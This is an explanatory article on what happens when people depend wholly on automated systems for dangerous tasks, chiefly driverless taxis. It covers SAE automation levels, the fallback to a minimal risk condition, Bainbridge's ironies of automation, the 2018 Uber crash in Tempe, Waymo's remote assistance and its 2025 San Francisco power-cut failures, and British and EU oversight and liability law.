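# Depending wholly on AI for dangerous tasks: oversight, safety assurance and liability

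## What it means to depend wholly on a machine

Whole dependence on a machine means that nobody present performs the task, monitors it or is responsible for taking over in time to prevent harm. Automated systems now perform some dangerous tasks this way. Driverless taxis are the example people are most likely to encounter. Some medical software reaches a finding without a clinician, and some light aircraft carry a system that can land them after the pilot collapses. The subject involves both engineering and law because an attentive person at the controls used to operate the machine and notice when something broke, and was also the person the police and the injured looked for afterwards.

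### Who does what in a driverless taxi

The driver's seat must stay empty during a ride with Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company. Riders aged eight and over may sit in the front passenger seat, according to Motor1's *Man Climbs Into Waymo’s Driver’s Seat. Then He Gets A Call*, so the person nearest the wheel may be a child. Waymo tells riders not to touch the steering wheel, pedals or gear shifter. They can still change the destination, add a stop, call support or have the car pull over, but none of these options lets them steer around a hazard. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* calls these tools almost entirely indirect.

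While the car moves, its software does all of the driving. Remote staff do not follow the trip on a screen. Ryan McNamara (2026), Waymo's head of global operations, described their work in a letter to US senator Edward Markey. When the software reaches an ambiguous scene, such as an obstacle in its path, it can send a request to an agent, who looks at the scene, offers advice and then returns to a pool to await a request from another car. This exchange, called remote assistance, usually lasts seconds. The software keeps driving in the meantime, usually resolves the scene before the advice arrives, and can reject the advice. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide for some 3,000 cars. That is one agent to roughly 43 cars, too few to watch every vehicle even with much of the fleet parked.

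Now the car approaches a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting. The passenger may be reading. No remote agent takes part, because Waymo, according to McNamara, does not rely on remote requests to avoid collisions in real time. The software detects the pedestrian and brakes, or fails to. The pedestrian must also judge whether the car will stop. The British accident-prevention charity RoSPA points out in *Automated Vehicles* (2026) that people on foot often judge this from a driver's eye contact or gestures, but this car has no driver.

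If something fails, the car pulls over, or stops in the road if that is safer, and Waymo asks the rider to stay belted in and contact support. The company may then send an employee, who can get into the driver's seat and finish the trip, according to InsideEVs' *‘Resisting The Urge’*. This human driver arrives too late to prevent the failure.

Some people doubt that these cars are as independent as the companies claim. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies Markey questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff help. It also cites a finding by federal crash investigators that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it wrong information. That case undercuts the industry's assurance that the software will ignore bad advice. But the car still has no human driver, because remote advisers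 can add risk without being able to brake. Tesla goes further than Waymo by letting remote staff drive, but Karen Steakley (2026), a policy director there, told Markey that they can take control only at 2 mph or less and can never exceed 10 mph. At those speeds they can move a stranded car but cannot rescue one in moving traffic.

### Supervising, standing by, and neither

Most cars with automated steering still need a human supervisor, who must watch the road continuously and correct the system. Others need only a standby human, who may stop watching but must take over when the system signals. People depend wholly on the vehicle when it needs neither. These three arrangements correspond fairly well to steps on the driving automation scale in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering association SAE International. The scale runs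 from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation.

| While the feature is on | Level 2 (partial) | Level 3 (conditional) | Level 4 (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Supervising human | Standby human | None needed for safety |
| Who steers and brakes | System | System | System |
| Who watches the road | Human | System | System |
| Who responds if the system cannot go on | Human | Human, on request | System |

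*Automated Vehicles* (2022), a report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the public bodies that review the law in Great Britain, explains most of the vocabulary behind the table. The driving task, or "dynamic driving task" in SAE's full term, has two parts: moving the car (steering, accelerating and braking), and detecting and responding to objects and events. A car can hold its lane and its distance while leaving much of the detecting to a person, who is still driving. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a public explanation of the SAE standard, gives this test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". An automated driving system, or ADS, is hardware and software that together perform the entire task.

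An ADS does so only within its operational design domain, the set of conditions for which its maker designed it. The domain may be limited by town, type of road, time of day, speed or weather. A car can leave its domain mid-journey if it starts to snow. If there is no driver aboard to notice the snow, the ADS must also correctly recognise that the conditions have changed.

SAE International (2016) defined fallback as the response of the user or the ADS after a relevant failure or an exit from the domain. The user or ADS must either continue the driving task or reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash. Fallback separates Level 3 from Level 4. At Level 3 the standby human performs the fallback and, in the SAE role table reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, also decides whether and how to reach a minimal risk condition.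 At Level 4 the system can perform the fallback unaided, so a person who sleeps through an alert does not create an emergency. The distinction confused enough people that SAE and the International Organization for Standardization clarified it in their joint revision, as SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) announced.

A "minimal" risk is still a risk, because a car can come to a stable stop in a live motorway lane. Waymo has a tool for this that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph from the lane onto the shoulder. According to McNamara, nobody had used it outside training by February 2026.

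A Level 4 taxi that stays inside its domain needs no driver, though people often suppose that only Level 5 does away with the human. SAE assigns levels by the designer's intention and says that no test could conclusively verify one, so a level is not a grade that the vehicle has earned, as people also assume. A passenger can therefore learn from "Level 4" who is supposed to handle a failure, but not how well the system will handle it.

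The standby role is also less settled than it looks in the table. SAE expects the standby human to react to an evident failure, such as a burst tyre, without a request from the system. German law adds "obvious circumstances" and French law adds emergency vehicles. The Law Commissions rejected all of these as too much to demand of someone who has been told they need not pay attention to the road. Someone playing loud music, for example, may not hear a siren. In the Law Commissions' view, the standby human should have to respond only to a clear and timely request. On that view, the person depends on the machine between requests as completely as a taxi passenger does.

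### Who could have acted, and who agreed

A licensed adult in the front seat of a Waymo can reach a working steering wheel but can't act as a backup driver. If a rider interferes with the controls, the car stops and alerts support, so the wheel gives the rider another way to end the trip but no way to correct the driving. A child in the same seat can reach the wheel but doesn't know how to drive. In a cab built without a wheel, even a skilled driver is as unable to take over as a child.

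The law has reason to treat these cases differently. Where a vehicle may need a standby human, the Law Commissions want that person licensed, sober and in the driving seat. They recommended an offence to cover, for instance, a group of friends, possibly drunk, who all sit in the passenger seats. In a vehicle authorised to run without anyone in charge, the same friends would be ordinary passengers. Being able to take over also exposes a person to blame, because after a crash somebody will ask the licensed adult behind the wheel why he did nothing or acted so late. The Law Commissions give the example of an automated driving system that turns the wrong way into a one-way street, and a human who takes over but cannot avoid a collision. They recommended a specific defence for that driver, since no competent person could have avoided the collision after taking over.

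People also differ in whether they chose to depend on the machine. A passenger in a driverless car ordered it through an app and can ask it to pull over, but a cyclist riding alongside did not order it and cannot ask it to stop. Cyclists and pedestrians have always depended on how strangers drive, though they could often read a human driver's face. Nobody can justify the risk they now run by saying they consented to it.

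For people outside the vehicle, the distribution of risk matters as well as its total. Groups representing pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and horse riders told the Law Commissions that existing road users should not face greater risks than they do now, even if automated vehicles reduce casualties overall. The Law Commissions agreed that it was important to avoid greater risks to particular groups. They worried, for example, that developers may have run too few test scenarios with wheelchairs. A wheelchair user who had never booked a ride could then face a higher risk even if the city's average risk had fallen.

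### What the attentive driver supplied

Taking the driver out removes at least five things.

1. Control. The driver steered, braked and watched the road, and held a licence as some evidence of being able to.
2. Rescue from failure. When a part broke, the driver tried to bring the car to a safe stop. It is easy to overrate this, since even fully engaged drivers, as the Law Commissions observe, often fail to remedy a blowout.
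3. Judgement in odd situations. Floods, strange road closures and approaching ambulances all called for it, and so did the small exchange of looks at a crossing.
4. Someone to blame. A driver who ran a red light had committed an offence, and a court could punish it.
5. A route to compensation. The driver had a name, an insurer and a duty to exchange details after a crash. At the scene of a Waymo collision, by contrast, Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs* invites the other party to scan a QR code on the driver's side door.

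Besides driving, a human driver also insures the car, secures the load and makes sure that children wear seat belts. For vehicles with nobody in charge aboard, the Law Commissions would make a licensed operator responsible for insurance and maintenance in most cases.

Safety assurance has to replace the control, rescue and judgement that a driver provided at the moment of danger, while looking at the actual road. This is hard because a developer has to show in advance, from tests, crash statistics and argument, that the software will cope with roads nobody has yet described. Somebody also has to keep checking the software after release, because no driver will make up for faults that the tests missed.

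Certification, the formal decision that a vehicle may go on the road, serves a narrower purpose. It replaces the driving test. The law has long separated rules for vehicle design from rules for driver conduct, and certification has to cover both. The Law Commissions point out that an ADS falls under both sets of rules because it is equipment that also determines how the vehicle behaves. Officials used to checking components must now assess something much closer to driving.

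When a machine replaces the person doing a task, liability rules must settle who is to blame and who pays, and these may be different parties. Suppose a speed camera catches a self-driving car doing 37 mph in a 30 mph zone. Under the Law Commissions' scheme, nobody would be fined automatically. The police would refer the case to a regulator, who would find out from the responsible company what went wrong and then choose a sanction. If a self-driving car injures someone, Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay the victim directly without proof of fault, so the victim can be paid before anyone has established who was to blame.

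This explains why the Law Commissions, after three rounds of consultation, wrote in January 2022 that a human driver "can no longer be the principal focus of accountability for road safety", and that new systems of safety assurance must operate both before and after vehicles drive themselves on public roads. The argument is that someone who has permission to look away cannot fairly answer for what he did not see, whether or not the software drives better than people. Because this would be true even of a mediocre system, the Law Commissions paired the conclusion with a demanding test. Before anyone may look away, an authority must be satisfied that the vehicle will drive safely and legally with no individual monitoring it. Much of the framework became law in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

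The word "principal" allows for other people to be held responsible too. A standby human who ignores a request to take over can still commit a driving offence once the time to respond has run out, as can a person who deliberately interferes with the system. The Law Commissions also wanted a named senior manager at the company to sign the safety case, the structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. That manager would face criminal sanctions for failing to exercise due diligence over whether the safety case was correct and complete, even if they had signed it long before any crash.

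## Why a person makes a poor backup for a reliable machine

A person kept at the controls in case a reliable machine fails rarely has to act, so they get little practice at acting and have little reason to keep watching. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made this argument about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Engineers and crash investigators still use it to explain why human backups fail.

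### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge argues that designers often see the human operator as unreliable and try to remove them. But designers can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so the operator is left with the rest. This usually includes checking that the automation works and taking over when it doesn't.

Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshoot, correct and overshoot again. An expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may have become inexperienced again, and will struggle to tell whether a dial is swinging because of a fault or because of their own clumsy corrections. They are also likely to be taking over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

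Knowledge fades in a similar way, and some of it has to be up to date. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must act at once, as the pilots in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes had to, decides with far less information. Bainbridge also reported a worry that the successors to the first people who supervised automated plants would lack the skills those people had learned by doing the work by hand.

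Bainbridge concluded that an operator who has to notice when the computer goes wrong "has been given an impossible task". The plant uses a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so nobody can check its decisions in real time. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable, perhaps in a case where human judgement was too poor to be trusted with the decision.

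She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Because operators of the most successful systems get the least practice at work, those systems might need the most spending on training. Where stopping a process is simple and cheap, she thought it should stop automatically. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought the response must be automatic and reliable, and that nobody should build the process if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

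Bainbridge expected people to remain part of automated systems, partly because she thought the public would not accept high-risk systems without a human component. Passengers in driverless taxis have since accepted the absence of a human, at least for the driving.

### Attention, takeover time and skill

Bainbridge took her evidence on attention from Norman Mackworth's 1950 vigilance research. In his best-known experiment, people watched a pointer step around a dial and reported the occasional double step. She concluded from such studies that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making people write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

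A driver supervising an automated car has more to look at than someone watching a dial, but may need to step in just as rarely. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reviewed later research on automation complacency, psychologists' term for monitoring a system too little because it seldom fails. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial plants, in air traffic control and in aviation crashes. It is weaker in simple tasks. People are also worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so improving the software can make its human supervisor less effective.

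A standby driver's value as a backup depends on how quickly they can return to driving after a request. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. Drivers took over sooner, on average, when the situation was urgent and when a sound or vibration alerted them. They took longer when they were holding a device or doing something else that occupied their eyes, as many people would be if they were allowed to look away. Age had no consistent effect.

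Zhang and colleagues also found that drivers reacted faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Laboratory times may therefore be optimistic, since the owner of a reliable car could go months without a takeover request. Averages also hide the drivers most at risk. When the average time was longer, individual times also varied more. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warned that some individuals could have taken much longer than the averages suggest, and that collisions come from these outliers. They added that the analysis covered how quickly people took over and not how well they drove afterwards, so a driver who grabbed the wheel quickly and swerved into the next lane would count as fast.

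A car can travel a long way before its driver takes over. The NTSB report includes one measured takeover, in which a professional test operator took manual control 3 seconds after an alert. At 30 metres a second, or about 67 mph, a car travels 90 metres in that time. UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane-keeping systems, allows a driver at least ten seconds after an ordinary takeover request before the car begins its own emergency manoeuvre, normally a stop. The car covers 300 metres in ten seconds at the same speed. The system keeps driving during this period, so the driver doesn't have to react instantly, but it has to identify the problem at least 300 metres ahead to give the driver the full ten seconds. It can do this for the end of a motorway section, which is on the map, but perhaps not for a person stepping into the road.

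A 2025 study from Poland provides some evidence of skill loss among doctors who had begun to use AI routinely to find growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. When these doctors worked without the AI, they found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients than before they began using it. This fits Bainbridge's prediction but does not prove that the AI caused the decline. The study was observational, comparing two periods without randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop.

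### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* classes the car as Level 3, but Uber required Vasquez to watch the road continuously rather than wait on standby, with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

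| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Returns to "other" and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
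| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as she takes the wheel | Begins to steer |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions. Although she was steadily crossing the road, it therefore kept treating her as a new object that was either standing still or moving along the next lane.

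Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent violent braking at false alarms. The safety driver was supposed to deal with a real emergency during that second, but the software gave her no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision entirely within its braking limit. Uber had also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

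Vasquez looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash. Records from the streaming service showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers disputed that she was watching it. They said she was reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

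The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In the same report, it described humans as "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. Both findings can be true, because a driver may be able to prevent a particular crash, but over thousands of uneventful trips some drivers will fail to prevent one. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's test cars had travelled it about 50,000 times.

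However, the half-hour limit on attention does not explain what happened. Vasquez's longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds and came on her first loop of the route, more than 23 minutes before the crash. Unlike Mackworth's subjects, who were trying to pay attention and failing, she seems to have stopped trying early on, which a company can do more about. Uber had cameras in its cars, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed the videos. About five months before the crash, it had also cut the operators in each car from two to one, removing a colleague who could have watched the road or reminded her to.

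### Who took the blame

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber itself. A prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that such a crash was bound to happen eventually because Uber had put her in the car without a second employee.

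The NTSB does not determine legal fault, but it named Vasquez's failure to monitor as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone collapses in a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a human operator can end up protecting the technology and its maker in a similar way, by bearing the reputational damage and the legal penalty.

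The Tempe case fits part of this description well. Vasquez, the operator, was the only person prosecuted, and she had not designed the braking delay, disabled Volvo's system or decided that one operator per car was enough. The part about control fits less well. She could have taken over at any moment by braking or steering, and Uber prohibited phone use. Watching television while driving at 45 mph is wrong whatever the driver's employer has done. The better objection to the outcome is that prosecutors treated her inattention as one person's offence, although Uber could have foreseen it and had tools to detect it.

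Owners of ordinary cars can be in a similar position without being paid for it. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that drivers of partly automated cars carry legal and moral responsibility without the information, training and control needed to manage the risk. They cite research suggesting that people blame these drivers even for crashes they had little ability to prevent. Courts do not always hold the driver solely responsible. In the Benavides case, a Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash.

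### The case for keeping a person

Human supervisors can still be useful. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a study by Chu and others of 26 safety drivers, who had learned to compensate for defective software by braking or steering early and by sharing tips with each other. A count of crashes would miss the ones these drivers prevented. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues more broadly that engineers treat variation in how people work as a liability when it is an indispensable asset. Few of the usual safety measures, such as procedures and training, would work if people did not adapt them. This is a good reason to value people who are doing a job, but a weaker reason to expect much from someone who has spent the past hour doing nothing. Drivers who compensate skilfully can also hide the software's defects from the people who should fix them.

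Defenders of a human role therefore propose to change the conditions in which the person works, for example by monitoring the driver. After the crash, Uber returned to two operators per car and installed a camera system that alerts both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. The NTSB said this "begins to address" the problem. The system would probably have caught Vasquez's long glances at her phone. But a camera only measures where someone is looking, and a driver can look at the road without taking it in, much as Bainbridge's operators copied numbers without taking them in. Cruder checks are easier to defeat. In another study that Mukherjee and colleagues describe, Tesla owners told interviewers that drivers could easily get around the requirement to keep their hands on the wheel.

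The other main remedies are longer notice and lower speeds. Mercedes-Benz combined them in Drive Pilot, which reached American customers in late 2023. Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* describes it as the first Level 3 system offered in the United States. On a suitable motorway, a driver could look at a phone but had to be ready to resume control within ten seconds of a request, according to electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026). This is close to the standby role that the Law Commissions favoured.

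The motoring site Carscoops gives the system's top speed as 95 km/h in Germany and 60 km/h in the United States. At 60 km/h a car covers about 167 metres in ten seconds, compared with 300 metres at 30 metres a second. The slower car also needs much less room to stop if the driver never responds.

These limits make the human's task manageable by giving the machine more of the work. Drive Pilot had to handle everything that happened during the ten seconds, including hazards it had not predicted. Uber's software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, so it could not have given ten seconds' notice even if it had recognised her at once. It also did not detect that it was failing until the last 1.2 seconds. A standby human cannot help with an error the system has not detected, however much notice the system is required to give.

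The restrictions also made the product less useful. In January 2026 electrive, citing the German newspaper Handelsblatt, reported that Mercedes would leave Drive Pilot out of its updated flagship, the S-Class. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the decision to rising costs, limited usability and changes among suppliers. The withdrawal suggests that a system that relies on low speeds and narrow conditions to make the driver's standby role safe is hard to sell. It is not evidence that drivers were failing to take over, since the reported reasons were commercial and practical.

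Mercedes replaced Drive Pilot with MB.Drive Assist Pro, which is meant to handle much of a journey from door to door but needs human supervision throughout. Customers therefore get a system that does more of the driving but that they have to watch more closely. Mukherjee and colleagues quote a warning from the US road safety regulator that a very good Level 2 system and a Level 3 system may look the same to an average driver. The trade publication WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is still developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph. At that speed, a car would travel about 360 metres during a ten-second notice period. The company has also begun testing a Level 4 system on public roads in Abu Dhabi, in a robotaxi based on the S-Class.

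## What human oversight becomes when nobody is at the controls

People still oversee driverless taxis, but they make most of their decisions for many cars at once and before any particular ride. They decide where and in what conditions the cars may drive, which software the cars run and how many go out. During rides, staff keep the service running and answer requests from the cars, and they can suspend the service if something goes badly wrong.

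### Decisions about the whole fleet

In *Written Testimony* for a US Senate hearing on 4 February, Mauricio Peña (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, described how the company makes its larger decisions. Waymo evaluates its system by twelve methods, and the person in charge of each method compares the results with the company's own criteria. A committee of senior leaders combines their reports and makes a recommendation. A board made up of Peña, the chief product officer and one of the two chief executives then decides. Waymo does not update the software, enlarge the fleet or extend the service area without this review.

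A driver judges one situation at a time and can correct a mistake a second later. The board has to judge in advance how the software will handle situations its members will never see, and if they are wrong, every car has the same fault.

Oversight during operation mostly means having enough capacity to handle remote requests. According to McNamara, Waymo tracks these requests by city and time of day to plan staffing. It also monitors the connection to the cars and moves work to another centre if one goes down. None of this involves watching the road, so the car itself has to deal with a sudden failure.

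### From a detected fault to a stop

If a sensor fails while a driverless car is moving at 45 mph in the middle lane of a busy road, a typical fallback has five steps.

1. The software detects the fault, for example because the sensor's data stop arriving or disagree with data from other sensors.
2. It works out what the car can still do. Waymo's cars carry redundant computers and sensors, so the car may still be able to drive, perhaps more slowly.
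3. It chooses a stopping place that the car can reach in this condition. A side street is usually better than the shoulder, and the shoulder is better than a live lane.
4. It drives there while still watching for other road users and braking for them.
5. It stops, turns on the hazard lights and alerts the company, whose staff speak to the passengers and arrange to recover the car.

The stop in the last step is the minimal risk condition. The sequence begins only if the software detects a fault, and Uber's software in Tempe did not treat its own uncertainty as a fault.

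Losing contact with remote staff can also trigger a fallback. Waymo designs its cars to find a safe place to pull over if they cannot keep a stable connection. Gerardo Interiano, an executive at the driverless truck company Aurora, told Senator Markey that if a truck's request went unanswered, it would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

A stopped car can be a hazard. In early March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that a police officer got into the car after about 30 seconds. He then needed nearly a minute, while talking to Waymo, to turn off the automated system and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the episode lasted less than three minutes. Stopping may have been the lowest-risk choice for the people in and around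 the car, but it delayed help for people elsewhere.

A UN working group's draft guidance, summarised by the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, says that an ADS must have strategies for detecting and responding to instructions from police and similar officials, such as an order to move out of the way. A manufacturer could meet this requirement through remote intervention or by letting the official drive, which would make a police officer the backup driver, as happened in Austin.

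### A request for advice

Most requests to remote agents concern something less urgent than a fault. Waymo (2024) gave the example of a car approaching roadworks with cones in an unusual pattern. The software sends a remote agent a query about which lane the cones are meant to close. The agent can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, rewind it and look at a 3D picture of what the software has detected.

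Because the software is still driving, it can delay acting on a remote agent's answer. In one case McNamara described, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter that route. A remote driver, by contrast, would steer and brake, and would have to spot the cyclist on a screen. Waymo says it has never used remote driving on public roads.

This difference determines how much delay matters. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 milliseconds from its centres abroad. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 30 mph, a car travels about 4 metres in that time. No research or federal standard has established a comparable limit for advice. Waymo's average time from request to answer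 is "a matter of seconds", most of which the agent presumably spends looking and deciding, so cutting a tenth of a second from the transmission would make little difference.

The location of the staff has still caused a political dispute. At the February hearing, Peña confirmed that some of them work in the Philippines, which alarmed both parties, according to SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* (2026). McNamara later told Markey that about half the agents are there and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan. The overseas agents need a Philippine driving licence, and Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places they serve. Only American staff handle collisions and calls with police.

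Markey's office objects to the longer delay, the foreign licences and the added security risk. The licence objection is stronger than the delay objection, because agents often have to interpret signs, cones and signals. The office has said Markey will introduce a bill covering location, delay, qualifications and reporting.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Philip Koopman challenges the distinction between giving advice and driving. Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, argues that supplying even one input can make someone a driver. In his view, one could say that a Waymo drops to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it requests help, then returns to Level 4.

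Waymo's partial answer is a 2025 audit of its programme by the German certification company TÜV SÜD. TÜV SÜD checked, among other things, whether the work counted as assistance rather than driving, and confirmed that the programme followed the industry's best practice. However, an industry consortium wrote that best practice, and Aurora says it led the effort to define the terms.

The distinction holds when the software can check the answer itself, for example by detecting whether a suggested path is clear. But the software often requests help because it cannot interpret something, and then it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. This may be why the Waymo in the school bus case followed bad advice. Koopman's classification still seems too strong, since a Level 2 supervisor must watch the road continuously and a remote agent does not, though the driving in the school bus case did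 depend on the agent's judgement.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire blacked out about a third of San Francisco, including its traffic lights. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asks a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the requests for confirmation came faster than staff could answer them. Cars stood still while they waited, and Waymo counted 1,593 stops of more than two minutes.

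*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how this affected the city's emergency services. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and firefighters at the substation had to move a third. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A California law set a 30-second limit on the wait to reach a person, effective July 2026.

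Seventy agents can be plenty on one day and too few on another, depending on how many requests arrive and how long each one takes. The average number of busy agents is the number of requests per hour times the minutes per request, divided by 60. Waymo keeps its request rate secret, so the rates and times used here are assumptions.

Waymo provides about 400,000 rides a week, or 2,400 an hour. Suppose each ride produces one request that an agent must answer, and each answer takes half a minute. Now suppose that in the power cut each of the 829 cars makes three requests per hour of driving, and each answer takes two minutes because the agent must make sense of a dark, crowded junction.

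| | Ordinary hour, whole fleet | Power cut, San Francisco | Power cut, rest of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour | 2,400 | 2,500 | 1,700 |
| Minutes per request | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Agents needed | 20 | 83 | 14 |

In the ordinary hour, 50 of the 70 agents are free. In the power cut, Waymo needs 97 agents and has 70.

The queue eventually levels off because a waiting car makes no new requests. With 14 agents busy elsewhere, 56 are left for San Francisco, and they can answer 1,680 requests an hour. At three requests per hour of driving, that keeps 560 cars moving. The other 269 are stopped at any given moment, for almost ten minutes each on average. One hour like this would produce roughly as many long stops as Waymo recorded in total, although other assumptions could give a similar figure. If each request had taken only half a minute, Waymo would have needed 35 agents and would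 have coped.

A small staff can support many cars when the cars get into difficulty for unrelated reasons, such as odd roadworks for one and a badly parked lorry for another, because the total number of requests stays fairly steady. If requests arrive independently, the number of busy agents typically varies by about the square root of its average, which is four or five when the average is 20. A few spare agents can cover that variation. A power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once, which raises the average itself by more than a few spare agents can cover.

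The event that leaves robotaxis needing remote help can also cut off that help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

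Suspending the service did not clear the streets either. Waymo stopped offering rides at about 5:55 p.m., more than three and a half hours after firefighters reached the substation, but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. The company told the cars to park and brought them back to depots "in waves", according to Smart Cities Dive. More than 96 percent of the long stops ended when the car drove on by itself. For the rest, KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo counted 62 recoveries by its own crews or tow trucks and two by first responders. The city, however, documented at least four cases in which first responders moved cars.

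Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. But the software's design also contributed. Waymo had added the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller. It is sensible for one car to ask a person to check a dark junction, but when hundreds of cars do it they can block traffic across a city.

Waymo changed its emergency procedures and staffing, and gave the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. Part of its remedy for overloaded human oversight was therefore to reduce the need for it. This may well be safer overall, but it relies more on the software's decisions and on the people who approved the update. It also addresses only power cuts, which are just one of the things that can affect many cars at once. KQED reported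 that on 4 July 2026 more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours.

### What the law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, override its output and stop it in a safe state. Oversight should suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so the article does not always require constant monitoring.

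A person miles away can order a moving driverless taxi to stop, but the taxi still has to find a safe place and drive there. The human power to halt it in a safe state therefore depends on the automated fallback.

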